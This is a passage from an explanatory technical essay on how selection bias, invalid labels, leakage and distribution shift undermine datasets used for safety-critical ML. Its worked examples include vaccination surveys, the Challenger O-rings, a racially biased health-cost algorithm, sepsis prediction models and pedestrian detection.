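The smallest survey was the most accurate, and its 95 per cent intervals contained the CDC figure in 10 of 11 waves. The Facebook survey's intervals were too narrow to see on a graph and far from the CDC figure. The CDC's count had faults too, such as late reports, but even a 10 per cent error in it could not explain a 17-point gap.

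The effective sample size follows from the error. A random sample of n people is typically wrong by σ/√n, and σ is about 0.5 when around half of people have had a dose. An error of 0.17 is therefore typical of a random sample of (0.5/0.17)², or about nine, people. Bradley and colleagues found that the Facebook survey's effective sample had already fallen below 10 in April.

Pollsters usually try to correct a lopsided sample by weighting, which means counting people from underrepresented groups more heavily. The Facebook survey's weights covered age and gender but not education. Adults with no more than a high-school education make up 39 per cent of the US population but were only 21 per cent of the survey's weighted sample, and they were less likely to have had a vaccine dose. This can explain only part of the error, because the Census survey weighted by education and race and was still 14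 points too high. People who answer surveys probably differ from other people of the same age, race and education.

The Axios-Ipsos survey involved more effort in recruitment. It used a panel that the polling company Ipsos recruits by randomly sampling postal addresses. Ipsos gives tablets and internet access to members who have none. The Census Bureau could invite only the roughly 81 per cent of households for which it had a mobile number or email address.

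Yang, Dempsey and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data*, found an even worse case in India, where about 25,000 weekly responses to the Facebook survey were only as accurate as a random sample of two people. But a sample this biased can still be good for estimating changes and differences, because subtracting one figure from another cancels any bias they share. When the researchers used the US survey to estimate how much vaccine uptake changed from one week to the next, the median error was 0.7 points and the effective sample size rose from 15 to about 10,000. For the difference between men and women, it rose from 7 to about 2,000.

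The error cancels only partly. Bradley and colleagues point out that the Facebook survey's error grew from a few points in January to 17 in May, and an error of 0.7 points a week adds up to about 10 points over 14 weeks. An engineer could likewise use a biased driving log to notice that hard braking is becoming more common, but not to measure how common it is. A slow trend might also come from a change in what the log leaves out.

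### From averages to fitted models

Meng's identity applies to averages, but a safety constraint often depends on another quantity, such as a maximum or minimum. Meng describes finding an equivalent identity for these as an open problem, so the existing one cannot be used to calculate the error in a limit set at the hardest recorded braking.

The formula does apply exactly to test scores. Once a model is trained, its penalty on each case is a fixed number, and its expected performance in use is the average of those numbers. If G is replaced by the penalty, ρ is the correlation between whether a case is in the test set and the model's penalty on it. If hard cases are less likely to enter the test set, the model's test score is better than its expected performance in use by the amount the formula gives.

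Training is more complicated because the learning algorithm compares many candidate models, and the bias can differ for each. The harm depends on why cases are missing. Suppose engineers fit a curve of stopping distance against speed. If they record mostly on fast roads, the curve can still be correct, as long as it has the right shape and the recorded stops are typical for their speed. If their equipment tends to miss the longest skids, the curve will be too low at every speed, and the rule based on it will be too permissive.

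Developers who know how their data were selected can correct for the bias. Laforgue and Clémençon (2019), in *On Statistical Learning from Biased Training Samples*, showed that an algorithm given a model of how the bias arose can learn from biased samples at a rate of the same order as from unbiased ones. In practice, developers rarely know that much. Liu, Wang and Altman (2026), in *A Practical Upper Bound on Selection Bias Effects in Medical Prediction Models*, give the example of the Epic Sepsis Model, which predicts a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its developers trained it on data from three US healthcare systems, hospitals across the country adopted it, and critics later found that it generalised poorly.

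Liu and colleagues propose a way to estimate how bad such a model could be before hospitals use it. Their upper bound on its average loss in the whole population is

bound = average over the training data of (w × φ × loss)

The weight w corrects for characteristics that developers can compare with national figures. If people on low incomes are 30 per cent of the population but 10 per cent of the records, each of their records counts three times. The factor φ covers characteristics, such as disability, that affected selection but for which no detailed national data exist. It is set for the worst case and is never less than 1. In experiments with simulated and real medical data, the bound stayed close to the true loss.

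The method requires every kind of patient in the population to have some chance of appearing in the records. If a group is missing altogether, developers have no cases to give extra weight to.

### Faithful samples and enriched samples

That requirement is a minimal form of coverage. Full coverage is hard to combine with representativeness when hazards are rare. If one stop in a thousand is an emergency stop, a faithful sample of 10,000 stops contains about ten emergencies. Engineers could instead enrich the dataset by combining 5,000 emergency stops with 5,000 ordinary ones. This would provide plenty of emergencies but make them 500 times as common in the dataset as they are in reality.

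This can badly distort a model's apparent performance. Suppose a detector recognises 99 per cent of emergencies and gives a false alarm at 1 per cent of ordinary stops. In the enriched dataset, 99 per cent of its alarms are real, but on the road only 9 per cent are. A car that braked hard at every alarm would brake unnecessarily about ten times for each real emergency.

Enrichment introduces a strong selection bias, but engineers can undo it because they chose it. They can restore the true proportions by counting each emergency stop as 0.002 of a case and each ordinary stop as 1.998 cases. They still need a representative sample to know those proportions. Meng notes that such weighting removes the bias when the chance of inclusion is known, but that this chance is almost never known when people or circumstances decide what enters the data.

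Even when a sample is representative, a model with a low overall error rate can fail everyone in a small group. Goldman and Tsotsos imagine a neural network with a 1 per cent error rate in an application that tolerates 5 per cent. Group A makes up 99 per cent of the population and group B the other 1 per cent. The network could be right about everyone in A and wrong about everyone in B, since 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.01. They call this network technically safe enough but unfair. It would also be unsafe if its job were to detect pedestrians and group B consisted of people in wheelchairs, because it would miss all of them.

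Reporting the error for each group separately would expose this failure, even with the ten or so members of B in a faithful test set of 1,000. Showing that the network works well for B takes far more cases. By the rule of three, the network must classify 300 cases from B without a mistake to put an upper bound of 1 per cent on its error rate for that group, and a faithful sample would need about 30,000 cases to include 300 from B. Collecting the 300 directly takes much less work, but developers can do so only if they have already thought of the group.

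### The Challenger launch

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke up shortly after launch, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had leaked through a booster rocket joint that rubber O-rings were supposed to seal. The evening before, NASA and the boosters' manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, had discussed whether cold would stop the O-rings from sealing, on a conference call that lasted about three hours. The forecast for launch time was 31°F (about −1°C).

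The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* contains testimony from people on the call. Thiokol's engineers recommended against launching below 53°F (12°C), the O-ring temperature on the coldest previous flight. Soot had blown past the O-rings in two joints on that flight. Someone objected that soot had also got past an O-ring on a flight at 75°F (24°C). The engineer Roger Boisjoly answered that the colder flight had leaked much more, but he could not quantify his concern when asked to.

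George Hardy of NASA said he was appalled by Thiokol's recommendation not to launch, but that he would not launch against the contractor's advice. Thiokol then asked for a five-minute break, which lasted about half an hour. During the break, senior manager Jerry Mason asked the head of engineering, Robert Lund, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. After the break, Thiokol recommended launching. Lund later testified that they had found themselves trying to prove that the motor would not work, and could not.

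One reason they could not prove it was a graph of O-ring damage against temperature. The statisticians Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley described it in a 1989 paper, part of which Cherry reprints in *Challenger*. It had seven points, one for each flight with damage to the O-rings in these joints, and they formed a rough U shape that suggested no effect of temperature. Flights without damage were missing because the participants felt that they added no information. The full record looks very different:

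| O-ring temperature | Flights with damage (on the graph) | Flights without damage (left off) | Share with damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 53–63°F | 4 | 0 | 100% |
| 66–81°F | 3 | 16 | 16% |

These counts use the temperatures that Montana State University lists for 23 of the 24 shuttle flights before the Challenger disaster. The teaching page *Space Shuttle Challenger* explains that the remaining flight's engine was lost at sea and could not be inspected. The Rogers Commission gives 3 damaged flights out of 20 in the warmer group, apparently because it includes that flight.

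On the graph, the damaged flights divide almost evenly between cold and warm. In the full record, every cold flight had damage and most warm flights had none. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones is 35 in 8,855, or about 0.4 per cent. This figure somewhat overstates the evidence, because the dividing line between cold and warm comes from the same data. The Commission concluded that damage was almost certain below 65°F.

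The graph included only the flights with damage, and all of them, so in Meng's terms R and G were identical and ρ was 1, the strongest selection possible. The graph therefore could not show how often damage occurred at any temperature. Its U shape also depended heavily on the 75°F flight, which had two damaged O-rings. Cherry asks whether people would have noticed the effect of cold if that flight had had only one damaged O-ring.

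Adding the 16 missing flights would have made the data representative of past launches, but the data would still not have covered a launch at 31°F, 22 degrees colder than any before. Dalal and colleagues used all 23 flights to estimate at least a 13 per cent chance of catastrophic joint failure at 31°F, compared with at least 2 per cent at 60°F. The estimate for 31°F depends on how the fitted curve behaves below 53°F, where they had no flights to check it against. The joint was probably even colder than 31°F. A committee of the U.S. House of Representatives reported that Thiokol later calculated that the joint was at 16°F at launch, partly because liquid hydrogen in the fuel tank had drawn heat from it.

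The engineers' limit of 53°F would have prevented this launch, but it was a weak constraint. It came from the coldest flight on record, which also had the most damage. The full record supported a limit of about 65°F.

### Can a set of test images be representative?

NASA could have corrected its graph because it had a complete list of flights. Goldman and Tsotsos argue that developers of computer vision have nothing comparable, and that a representative set of test images is out of reach in most applications. Their argument runs as follows:

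1. In a safety-critical application, developers need to know a model's error rate over all the images it could receive, with a small margin of error.
2. They cannot list those images and draw from the list at random. A conservative estimate of how many different images a camera could take at a resolution of 1,200 by 1,200 pixels is 10⁴⁰⁰.
3. They fill quotas instead. They choose categories, often decide how many images each one needs, and collect them with search engines or cameras. This gives reliable estimates only under strict conditions, for example that the choice within each category is close to random.
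4. The resulting test sets tend to flatter the models. Classifiers trained on two standard image collections, ImageNet and CIFAR-10, did much worse on new test sets, even though researchers had assembled these in the same way as the originals.
5. Nobody can measure the bias from the test set itself. Correcting it by weighting would take a census or a good random sample of images, which developers do not have.

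They conclude that a good score on held-back images cannot show that a model is safe, however many images there are, and that evaluators should concentrate on how the model reaches its decisions.

There is a strong argument that images from the web are unrepresentative, because a photograph that nobody has put online cannot enter the dataset. Models also scored lower on the new ImageNet and CIFAR-10 test sets, which suggests that results can change even when researchers carefully imitate the original collection procedure.

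Their estimate of how large the error could be is less convincing. They suppose that ρ is about 0.1 and that the test set contains half of all possible images, and find that such a test set is no better than 100 random images. If there are 10²⁰ possible images, nobody could collect half of them, and ρ could not be 0.1 for a test set of realistic size. With a million images, the square root in Meng's identity is ten million, so a ρ of 0.1 would make the error in the model's accuracy 500,000, when it cannot exceed 1. Even in real surveys, ρ alone is a poor guide to the error. Yang and colleagues found that ρ for the Facebook survey was about half as large in India as in the United States, but the error was more than twice as large because the survey reached a smaller fraction of the population.

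How much a test set understates the error rate depends on how much less likely failures are than successes to be included. If they are half as likely, a true error rate of 2 per cent will appear as about 1 per cent, whether there are a million possible images or 10²⁰. Some applications can tolerate an underestimate of that size. The serious danger is a kind of image that causes failures and has no chance of being in the test set.

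Developers can also take a random sample without a list of all possible images. Goldman and Tsotsos accept this for a hospital that keeps every X-ray it takes in a year. If the hospital's X-rays change little from year to year, the archive can serve as a random sample of its images. Using the archive for other hospitals also requires assuming that their X-rays are similar.

The same reasoning applies to vehicle fleets, which Goldman and Tsotsos do not discuss. If each car saves a few seconds of video at random times, every moment of the fleet's driving has the same known chance of entering the test set. Saving video only when a car brakes hard would not produce a random sample, because it would leave out pedestrians the car failed to detect. Even a random sample represents only the roads and weather the fleet has driven in, and hazards that are rare there will be rare in the sample, so developers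 would still need a separate test set with more of them.

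## Validity: whether the data measure the right thing

Neither size nor representativeness makes a dataset valid, because its inputs and labels may still measure something other than what the safety constraint is about. A health system could keep a record of every patient, leave nobody out, and still have written down what each one cost instead of how ill each one was. The selection error in Meng's identity would then be zero, because the records cover the whole population. But if G is the recorded quantity and G* is the one that matters, an error remains:

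error = average(G) − average(G*)

The number of records does not appear in this expression, and held-out test records contain the same wrong quantity. Finding the fault requires measuring G* separately or knowing how the records were produced.

### Health cost as a stand-in for illness

A proxy is a label that stands in for the quantity of interest. In *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined a proxy in a commercial algorithm that US health systems use to choose patients for extra care. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year. In the system they studied, patients with scores above the 97th percentile were automatically identified for a programme with dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The score was supposed to reflect future health needs, but the developers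 had trained the algorithm to predict the next year's medical spending.

The researchers had the algorithm's scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients, along with their bills, diagnoses and laboratory results. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients 3.8, so the algorithm was not fair when judged on illness. It looked fair when judged on cost, because Black patients in the top 5 per cent of scores later cost $35,541 a year and White patients $34,059. The algorithm did not use race as an input. The bias arose because Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, so an accurate forecast of spending understated how ill they were. The difference in spending was perhaps due to poorer access to care, mistrust or differences in how doctors treated them.

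To estimate the effect on who got help, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until those at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of the selected group rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. The simulation probably overstates what a better label could achieve, because it used illnesses that no algorithm would have data on when it assigned the scores. In a more realistic experiment, they trained three new models in the same way but with different labels, and looked at the 3 per cent of patients whom each model ranked highest.

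| Label used in training | Share of all costs in top group | Share of all active chronic conditions in top group | Black patients in top group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the label nearly doubled the share of Black patients, but review by doctors made little difference. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2 per cent were Black. The share would have been 18.3 per cent if doctors had picked at random among patients with similar scores, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

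The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients, about 75 times as many, and found the same bias. A new label that combined predicted health with predicted cost reduced the bias by 84 per cent. The count of chronic conditions is also a proxy, because it includes only diagnosed illnesses. If some patients see doctors less often, part of the bias may remain in the new label.

### Outcomes that protection has changed

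Death is a much less ambiguous label than cost, but it can mislead if somebody acted to prevent it. In the mid-1990s, a US project trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. One model learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients, so a hospital that relied on it might have sent them home. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, explain that patients with asthma died less often because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care.

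The arithmetic is simple. If a group's risk without protection is k times everyone else's, and protection prevents a fraction e of its deaths, the records will show a relative risk of

k × (1 − e)

A high-risk group can look safer than average in medical records if it receives extra care that prevents enough deaths. Suppose that 10 per cent of ordinary patients die, that 20 per cent of asthma patients would die with ordinary care, and that asthma patients instead receive intensive care, which prevents three-quarters of those deaths. The records then show a death rate of 5 per cent for asthma patients, and a model fitted to them will rate these patients as safer than ordinary patients, even though they would be twice as likely to die with the same care.

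The same thing can happen wherever a system already has good protection. A dangerous junction with traffic lights may have fewer crashes than a quiet one without them. A prototype car whose safety driver always brakes in time will have no collisions, however badly its software judges distance. The better the protection works, the less necessary it looks in the data. A constraint fitted to such data becomes over-permissive once someone uses it to justify removing the protection.

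Held-back test data would not have exposed the asthma problem, because the asthma patients in the test set had also received intensive care. Correcting the model could have lowered its test score. The team noticed the problem only because this model consisted of readable rules. Neural networks were more accurate, with an AUROC of 0.86 on one dataset against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method. (The AUROC is the chance that a model ranks a random patient with the outcome above a random patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.) The project still chose logistic regression, because nobody could tell what else the networks had learned.

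That caution seems to have been justified. Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues used records of 14,199 pneumonia patients to fit a model made of separate curves, most of which showed the effect of a single input. The asthma pattern appeared again, and the model also rated chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain as protective. The researchers suspected that, as with asthma, these patients got earlier and more aggressive care. According to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a conference abstract, they believe the 1990s network had learned similar patterns for chest pain and heart disease without anyone noticing.

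An expert can delete the asthma curve or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk, but no one can tell from the records how far to raise it. Finding out would mean withholding intensive care from some asthma patients at random, which would be unethical. The National Academies say more generally that methods for learning causes instead of correlations often require controlled interventions, which safety-critical applications may not allow.

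Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, calls the uncorrected model a good one for health insurers. An insurer wants to know how many asthma patients will die with the care they usually get, and the records are valid for that question. They are not valid for a doctor deciding whether to provide that care, who needs to know how many would die without it.

### Sepsis labels that come too late

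Doctors' decisions also affect a model's inputs. In the pneumonia records, patients who did not get a particular blood test were at lower risk, probably because doctors tend not to order it for people who look well. A missing test result therefore gave the model information about the doctor's judgment.

This can make an alarm look much more useful than it is. The first version of the Epic Sepsis Model used antibiotics as an input, so if a doctor suspected sepsis and prescribed them, the model could use the prescription to predict what the doctor already believed. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested the model on 77,582 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 4.9 per cent of which involved sepsis. They varied how late a prediction could come and still count.

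| Predictions counted | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged stays with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any time before discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before that and before clinicians acted | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Clinicians were counted as having acted once they ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test (another blood test used when sepsis is suspected). In 85 per cent of sepsis cases, they acted before the patient met the formal criteria. Among patients flagged before clinicians acted, 5 per cent had sepsis, about the same as among all patients, so these alerts gave doctors no useful information.

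Clinicians' orders explain only part of the decline, because any model has less information early in a stay. Kamran and colleagues also built a simple model that didn't use clinicians' orders, and its AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51 when they excluded predictions made after clinicians acted. The Epic model's AUROC fell further, from 0.62 to 0.47. Early sepsis was hard for both models to predict, and the Epic model's dependence on treatment probably made its predictions worse.

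*Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds* (Becker's Hospital Review) quotes Epic's reply that other organisations had published evidence that the model benefits patients. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which the odds of dying in hospital from sepsis were 44 per cent lower after the alerts began. However, that study identified sepsis from billing codes, and staff who were looking harder for sepsis may have recorded more mild cases. This would lower the death rate among recorded cases even if the alerts saved nobody.

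The time attached to a label can also be wrong for the model's purpose. Many sepsis models take both their label and the time of onset from Sepsis-3, a consensus definition. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment times* describes a survey in which 153 clinicians read accounts based on eight real cases. On average, they recommended starting antibiotics 7.0 hours before the patient met the definition. A model that perfectly predicted the Sepsis-3 label four hours ahead would still be three hours later than the clinicians' average recommendation.

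In 2022 Epic released a second version, which hospitals adapt using their own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 visits to four health systems. Its AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.92, and still between 0.80 and 0.90 for predictions made before clinicians acted. This is a large improvement, although the figures exclude the 10 to 30 per cent of sepsis cases in which patients met the definition within an hour and before a blood count was available.

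Dutta and colleagues found a similar AUROC of 0.89 in a Massachusetts health system. It stayed the same when they excluded predictions made after orders for blood cultures or antibiotics, but fell to 0.75 when they excluded those made after the first lactate order. The model's AUROC also depended on how sepsis was defined. It was 0.85 with the CDC's surveillance definition and 0.94 with the definition US hospitals use for quality reporting.

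Even the second version has a gap in its label. In Wong and colleagues' study, a patient counted as a sepsis case only if they had a culture and antibiotics. If every doctor missed a case and the patient never got treatment, the patient counted as free of sepsis. An alert for that patient would be the most valuable kind, but the evaluation would record it as a false alarm.

### Pedestrians whom nobody marked

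Labels can also be missing because an annotator overlooked something. *Finding Label and Model Errors in Perception Data With Learned Observation Assertions* (Kang, Arechiga and colleagues, 2022) reports that the vendors who label recordings for a large autonomous-vehicle development centre can often supply wrong labels. The paper's software learns what ordinary labels look like from existing datasets and earlier models, then ranks unusual cases for a person to check. On real datasets, its precision (the share of selected cases that were real errors) was up to twice that of earlier methods. The software reduces the work of checking but does not show how many errors remain, and it may miss errors that are also present in the datasets and models it learns from.

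Blind spots matter most when the annotators and the detector share them. Suppose a set of recordings contains 1,000 pedestrians and annotators mark 900. A detector finds 880 of the marked pedestrians and 10 of the other 100. Recall, the share of pedestrians found, then comes out as:

measured recall = 880/900 = 97.8%

true recall = (880 + 10)/1,000 = 89%

The detector misses 11 per cent of pedestrians, five times the 2.2 per cent measured in the test. The missing labels distort recall because people in dark clothing or half hidden behind a van are hard for both annotators and detectors to see. If the detector found unmarked pedestrians as often as marked ones, true recall would also be 97.8 per cent. Training on the same labels makes the distortion worse, because each unmarked pedestrian counts as background and the learning algorithm penalises the detector for finding one.

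A second annotator helps only if the two make different mistakes. Suppose there are 1,000 pedestrians and each annotator marks 900. If their errors are independent, they will agree on about 810, and the usual estimate of the total, 900 × 900/810, gives the correct 1,000. If they tend to miss the same people, they might agree on 880. The estimate is then only about 920, and 80 pedestrians are missing from both sets of labels despite the high agreement.

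*Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) describes systems in which large models label images and video while people verify complex scenes. This saves effort and makes labels more consistent, but the model can repeat the same mistake throughout the dataset. If the labelling model and the detector learned from similar images, they are likely to miss the same pedestrians. A more independent check uses data from a different instrument, such as thermal images of pedestrians or Zhang and colleagues' helicopter footage of vehicle movements.

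### Why random errors do less harm

Engineers sometimes object that perfect labels are unnecessary because models tolerate noise. For random errors, there is a good mathematical reason to agree. Suppose annotators wrongly flip a fraction p of yes-or-no labels, regardless of what is in the image. If a certain kind of image really contains a pedestrian with probability q, its labels will say "pedestrian" with probability

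p + (1 − 2p) × q

If every label has the same chance of being flipped, and that chance is below one half, the more likely answer is still the more likely label. A model that gives the more likely answer will therefore learn the same answers as it would from perfect labels, given enough data. With a tenth of the labels flipped, it needs roughly 1.6 times as many examples.

The argument fails when labelling errors depend on the image. If annotators overlook 60 per cent of pedestrians in dark clothing at night, most images of such pedestrians will be labelled "no pedestrian", and the model that best fits the labels will predict "no pedestrian" for them too.

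Even random labelling errors are a problem when the event is rare or the safety target is strict. If one stop in 1,000 is an emergency and annotators flip 1 per cent of labels, the records will contain about 11 times as many emergencies as occurred. Test labels have to be even more accurate, because with 1 per cent of them wrong, a perfect model would appear to fail about 30 of the 3,000 tests needed under the rule of three to bound the failure rate at one in 1,000.

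### Leakage between training and test sets

A test with accurate labels can still be invalid if information from the test set reaches the model during training, which is called leakage. This can easily happen by accident with video. If developers shuffle all their frames and hold back a tenth for testing, nearly every test frame will have a near copy in the training set. A detector that recognises 99 per cent of the pedestrians in its training data and 85 per cent of new ones would score close to 99 per cent on this test. It would score close to 85 per cent if the developers instead held back entire drives, filmed in different places from those in the training set.

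Medical records need the same care because one patient may have many visits. Dutta and colleagues trained the sepsis model on patients from early 2023 and tested it on visits from 2024, and no patient appeared in both groups.

Developers' choices can also cause leakage. Suppose they test 100 models, each with a true accuracy of 90 per cent, on the same 1,000 cases and keep the best. If the models' errors are independent, the winner will score about 92 per cent by luck. The retraining loop that Abbaspour and colleagues describe, in which developers relabel a model's mistakes and train on them, creates a similar risk. It is a sensible way to improve a model, but if the mistakes come from the test set, the developers need new recordings for the next test.

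### When simulated data are valid

Simulation avoids some of these faults. A simulator places every pedestrian itself, so it can label them all, including those a human annotator would overlook. Engineers can also run simulated experiments that would be unethical in reality, such as removing the safety driver to see whether the car crashes, which recordings of a supervised car cannot show. Abbaspour and colleagues cite Adver-City, a simulated dataset that recreates dangerous road layouts from real accident reports and adds glare and heavy fog.

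The labels in a simulated dataset may be perfect while the inputs are wrong. If programmers assume that cars can brake at 7 m/s² on a wet road, a million simulated stops from 30 m/s will each take about 64 m. If real cars manage only 4 m/s², they will need 112.5 m. The simulation can test whether the software behaves properly under the braking assumption, but it can't test the assumption itself. Generative models, which learn from real recordings to produce artificial scenes, have a related weakness. If the recordings contain no emergency stops, any that the model generates are guesses.

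A simulation is valid evidence for a safety limit if it accurately reproduces the quantity the limit is based on, even if its images look unrealistic. A simulator that supplies the exact position of every car, as in the TeraSim tests, can therefore be adequate for testing how software plans a route. Researchers can check a simulator's accuracy by running the same situation in the simulator and on a test track and comparing the results.

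Suppose a model first detects a pedestrian at 60 m in simulated fog but at 45 m in real fog. With a reaction time of 1 second and braking of 6 m/s², a car can stop within 60 m from about 77 km/h, so engineers who trusted the simulator would set that as the speed limit for fog. To stop within 45 m, the car must travel no faster than about 65 km/h. At 77 km/h, it would still be moving at about 48 km/h when it reached the pedestrian. Comparing simulated and real detection distances once on a track would reveal the error for this kind of fog, but engineers would need further comparisons before trusting the simulator for snow or for a different camera.

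## Distributional shift between training and use

A dataset that is large, representative and correctly measured when engineers collect it can stop being representative if the system later operates in different conditions. For example, brakes wear, hospitals buy new scanners, and robotaxi companies expand into cities with different weather. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) lists this drift among the unsolved problems of using training examples in place of a written specification.

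### Covariate, label and concept shift

Let x be a model's input and y the correct answer. Their joint distribution factors in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x) = P(y) × P(x | y)

Here P(y | x) is the probability of an answer given the input. A shift is any difference between P(x, y) in the training data and P(x, y) in use. The three standard kinds differ in which factor changes:

- In covariate shift, P(x) changes but P(y | x) does not. A pedestrian detector that learned mostly from daylight images starts working at night.
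- In label shift, P(y) changes but P(x | y) does not. An epidemic makes pneumonia more common, but an infected lung looks the same on an X-ray as before.
- In concept shift, P(y | x) changes. A following distance that was safe with new brakes becomes unsafe as they wear.

*Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) defines covariate shift under the name "individual selection bias". A lopsided choice of training inputs is mathematically the same as a later change in the inputs.

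Label shift can break a safety constraint even if the model's error rates stay the same. Suppose an X-ray test catches 90 per cent of pneumonia cases and wrongly flags 5 per cent of other patients. A clinic sends home everyone the test clears, and requires that at most one in 500 of them has pneumonia. When 1 per cent of patients have pneumonia, about one in 940 of those sent home has it. If an epidemic raises the share of patients with pneumonia to 10 per cent, the figure rises to about one in 87, which exceeds the clinic's limit.

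The 30 m following distance also illustrates concept shift. If the follower's brakes wear until they are as weak as in the wet-road example, the car needs 67.5 m at the same speed. A model whose only inputs are the speed and the gap receives the same values as before, but its answer is now wrong. If engineers add brake wear as an input, the change is a covariate shift instead, because the relation between the full set of inputs and safety is unchanged. Whether a change is a concept shift or a covariate shift therefore depends partly on what the sensors record.

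### A change in the mix of conditions

The simplest shift changes only how often each condition occurs. Suppose a detector makes errors on 1 per cent of images by day and 10 per cent at night. If 5 per cent of its use is at night, its overall error is

0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 10% = 1.45%

If 40 per cent is at night, for example because a taxi company extends its hours, the error becomes

0.60 × 1% + 0.40 × 10% = 4.6%

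The overall error has more than tripled, although the detector is no worse by day or at night. If developers report the two rates separately, anyone can calculate the overall error for any mix of day and night. No one can do the same for a mix that includes fog if the developers have never measured the error in fog.

Error can also grow gradually as conditions move away from the training data. Sikar and Garcez (2024), in *Evaluation of autonomous systems under data distribution shifts*, tested a neural network that steers a car in a simulator. They brightened or darkened its images by adding the same number to every pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 255. The network could only just follow the correct steering when they added 80, and it failed to steer at 120. They put the safe limit between 40 and 80 and proposed that a system should hand over control beyond such a limit, which requires detecting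 the shift during operation. Their images came from earlier recordings, so a steering error never affected the next image. In a moving car it would, which could make the safe limit lower.

### Importance weighting

Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving Predictive Inference Under Covariate Shift by Weighting the Log-Likelihood Function*, analysed the standard correction for covariate shift. Each training example gets the weight

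w(x) = P_use(x) / P_train(x)

so that inputs that are more common in use count for more. If the weights are right, the weighted average loss on the training distribution is an unbiased estimate of the loss in use.

Suppose a test set has 950 images taken by day and 50 taken at night, but 40 per cent of the images the detector processes in use will be taken at night. Each day image gets a weight of 0.6/0.95, or about 0.63, and each night image gets a weight of 0.4/0.05, or 8. The weighted error is 4.6 per cent, which matches the error expected in use.

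The price is a less precise estimate. A common measure of the effective sample size is

effective n = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

The effective sample size for these 1,000 images is about 279. The 50 night images carry 40 per cent of the total weight, so a few atypical ones can change the result substantially. With only 10 night images, each would need a weight of 40, and the effective sample size would fall to 61.

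Developers can weight the training loss in the same way, but it doesn't always help. Shimodaira showed that weighting helps in large samples when the model is too simple to fit the whole relation, such as a straight line through curved data, because the weights determine where the line fits well. If the model can represent the true relation, the unweighted fit is more precise. Large neural networks are closer to this second case. Byrd and Lipton (2019), in *What Is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found that the effect of the weights tended to fade as training went on, since there is little trade-off between examples when a network fits all of them.

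Weighting cannot help where training data are absent, as with patient groups missing from medical records, because P_train(x) is then zero and the formula divides by zero. If there are no night images, software that estimates the weights may instead give high weights to the dusk images that look most like night, and produce a plausible figure with no evidence behind it. The foam-impact model that NASA used for the space shuttle Columbia lacked data on large impacts, and reweighting the small ones could not have supplied it. Weighting also does not correct concept shift, because it changes how much each recorded answer counts, not the answers themselves. For example, reweighting data from a million stops with new brakes gives no information about how worn brakes perform.

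Label shift has its own correction, which needs no new labels. If the X-ray test catches a share s of cases and wrongly flags a share f of other patients, and a share a of all patients now trigger it, the new share of patients with pneumonia is

(a − f) / (s − f)

Before the epidemic, 5.85 per cent of patients test positive. If 13.5 per cent do later, the formula gives the share with pneumonia as (0.135 − 0.05)/(0.90 − 0.05), or 10 per cent. But a new X-ray machine that raised the false alarm rate from 5 to 12.7 per cent would produce the same 13.5 per cent without an epidemic. The clinic would have to check some of the flagged patients by other means to tell whether the epidemic or the machine caused the rise.

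### A bound on the error in use

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A Theory of Learning from Different Domains*, worked out how far a model's error can rise under a shift. For a model h that answers yes-or-no questions, their bound is

error in use ≤ error in training conditions + d/2 + λ

The first term is the ordinary error rate, which developers can estimate from held-back data.

The second term measures the differences between training inputs and inputs in use that this family of models can detect. Any two models in the family disagree at some rate in training conditions and at some rate in use. The largest difference between those two rates, over all pairs of models, is d/2. Estimating it requires inputs from both settings but no correct answers.

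The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of error in training conditions and error in use that any single model in the family could achieve. If the relation between inputs and answers has changed, no model can do well in both, and λ is large.

The proof takes three steps. Let h* be the model that achieves λ.

1. In use, h is wrong at most as often as h* is wrong plus as often as h and h* disagree.
2. They disagree in use at most d/2 more often than in training conditions, by the definition of d.
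3. In training conditions, they can disagree only when at least one of them is wrong, so at most as often as the sum of their errors there.

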